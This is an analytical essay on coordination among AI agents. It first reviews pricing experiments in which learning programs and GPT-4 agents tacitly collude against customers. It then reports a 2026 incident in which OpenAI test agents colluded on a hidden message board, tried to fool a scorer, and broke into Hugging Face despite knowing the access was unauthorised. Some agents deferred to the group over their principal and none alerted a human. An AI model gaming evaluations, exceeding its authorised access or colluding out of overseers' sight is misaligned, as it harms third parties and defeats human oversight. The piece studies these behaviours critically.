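In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated markets in which competing firms let learning programs set their prices. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which each program keeps a table of how profitable every price has been in every situation, updates it after each round, and tries random prices less and less often. In the main experiment, two programs each chose from 15 prices, with only the previous round's prices as input. They started with no information about the market, could not send messages, and were not instructed to collude.

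The programs faced a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table below applies the paper's formulas to 100 potential customers and a product that costs £1 to make. The first row shows the prices that would maximize the firms' combined profit. The last row shows the competitive prices, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price.

| Prices | Firms' profits per round | Customers who buy nothing |
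|---|---|---|
| Both charge £1.92 | £34 each | 27 |
| One charges £1.66, the other £1.92 | £41 and £20 | 16 |
| Both charge £1.47 | £22 each | 6 |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains £7 in that round. But if the rival responds with a price war, the firm loses about £11 in each round at the competitive price, compared with keeping prices high. A program that gives weight to future profits can therefore do better by not undercutting, as long as it predicts that the rival would respond.

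To measure how far the programs got, Calvano and colleagues calculated

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under full competition and 100% if the firms act like a single monopolist. It averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings for how the programs learned and experimented. At 85%, each firm in the table would earn about £32 per round.

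Calvano and colleagues examined what the programs did after a price cut, because high prices alone might mean only that badly trained programs had not learned that undercutting was profitable. The rival responded with lower prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the earlier level. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish a price cut, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Making the programs give much less weight to future profits reduced the profit gain from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 points of that 16% could come from limiting them to 15 prices.

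The main weakness of this evidence is that the programs were slow to settle down. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds, which would be 97 years if they changed prices once an hour, though prices began to rise much earlier. Collusion was still substantial with three or four firms, but there was less of it.

### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need that much practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a very similar market. Two agents, each acting for one firm, competed for 300 rounds. Their instructions made the firm's long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion. The agents were not told that their competitor was also a computer program.

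The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. In the first set, they told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded the agents that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first set led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first set also knew that lower prices sell more, and said so when asked, so the reminder apparently changed what the agents paid attention to.

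Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the notes the agents wrote for themselves between rounds. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers returned each market to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worry about price wars can keep prices up, but the agents mentioned price wars so rarely that this worry may be only part of the explanation.

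The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and with pairs of agents that use different pricing algorithms. It also reports similar behaviour in auctions, where the agents act for the bidders and the seller loses.

Agents can also collude by doing different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between them. As with the couriers who had to go to different addresses, a measure of how similar the agents' choices were could have missed the coordination.

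The agents in these experiments mostly served their principals, the firms, well, except when they set prices even higher than a monopolist would, which sometimes happened and costs the firms money. The firms hadn't asked for collusion, but finding a profitable tactic without being told to isn't disobedience. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, these agents have direct alignment but not social alignment. Two agents that each serve their own firm also reach an outcome that is good for both firms, which the farmers' pumps failed to do for the farmers, but customers pay higher prices as a result.

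Pricing agents that collude would be working against a firm that had told its agent to compete fairly, or that wanted above all to avoid trouble with regulators. Calvano and colleagues note that competition law usually targets explicit agreements, which these programs never make. But Fish and colleagues quote an American antitrust official who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm that takes this warning seriously wants to avoid trouble with regulators, and the instruction to maximize profit leaves that out.

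### The attack on Hugging Face

Two accounts of the July 2026 incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research.

OpenAI gave its agents a set of 898 cybersecurity exercises. In each, an agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the exercises were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another.

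Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for other agents. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data there.

The agents were mainly trying to pass their tests. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required data without solving the exercises, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's investigators had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack, and an agent could have several:

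| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access or credentials that the group could share | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling it a primary driver of the incident, but agrees that thinking about the scorer led many agents to continue. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer judged it. METR's investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

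The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the data, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had. OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

### How well did the agents work together?

Together, the agents did things that METR thinks even a very long-running agent probably could not have done alone. Some searched for weaknesses, some looked for credentials, and others organized the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR's investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to that coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a task, asking others to wait, and vetoing a plan.

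Many agents cooperated even when they risked failing their own test. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help the others. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, especially agents with little time left or little hope of passing, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent with a large remaining budget was reluctant to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. METR saw no sign of agents benefiting from the shared work without contributing to it.

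The agents also often failed to coordinate. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied in time.

The records were far too long for people to read, so METR's investigators relied heavily on AI models to analyse them, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They warn that this model may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. In their six days at OpenAI, they also covered only part of the agents' activity, which had begun in May and continued until 19 July.

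### Whom were the agents serving?

The agents' principal was OpenAI, which wanted to know what each agent could do on its own within the rules. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness. Cheating to pass would not have served OpenAI, even though it had set the test, because it could not have learned from the result whether the agents could solve the exercise. When an exercise was impossible, an agent could have served OpenAI better by saying so and stopping.

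Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so this was not an honest misunderstanding. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. The attack failed OpenAI and also harmed Hugging Face, which was never the agents' principal.

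Some agents seem to have begun treating the group as their principal. One reasoned, "We should obey collective", and OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. In one example, an agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

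Deference to the group could also restrain an agent. One agent wanted to email a real researcher to request access to a dataset, but first asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents refused to take part in the attack.

How much the group changed the agents' behaviour is less clear. Agents were already trying to cheat when they found the message board, so their unfaithfulness didn't begin with coordination. Coordination clearly made them more capable, and at least some gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. Of 533 agents already using the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found and used the board may have been unusually determined to cheat. Neither account compares the same agents working alone and in a group,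 so the incident doesn't settle whether groups make agents less faithful, as Carichon and colleagues claim.

Teaching agents to work together may backfire. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and communicate with others on the same task, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as an extension of this habit. That is plausible, but OpenAI's post doesn't report an experiment that would confirm it. The incident is also weak evidence of how often OpenAI's public products would behave this way. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, running agents with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold.

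### Was it collusion?

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, a trade-press report, describes the incident as collusion. It meets only half of Hammond and colleagues' definition. The agents cooperated when OpenAI didn't want them to, but they weren't competitors, since one agent's pass didn't reduce another's chances. The incident better fits Hammond and colleagues' looser use of "collude" in their warning that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has.

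The pricing experiments and the attack both show that agents can coordinate well while harming people, and in the attack the agents also failed their own principal. Neither shows that the word "alignment" misled anyone. None of the pricing researchers presents the agents' coordination as good for customers. OpenAI was slow to recognize the danger, but not because it assumed that agents that worked well together were also loyal. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant that was.

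OpenAI's account calls actions "misaligned" when they went against the agents' assigned tasks, which is close to a lack of intent fidelity. Under the heading "Multi-agent alignment", it describes new training that teaches models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. In this sense, an agent can be better aligned if it refuses to go along with its peers.
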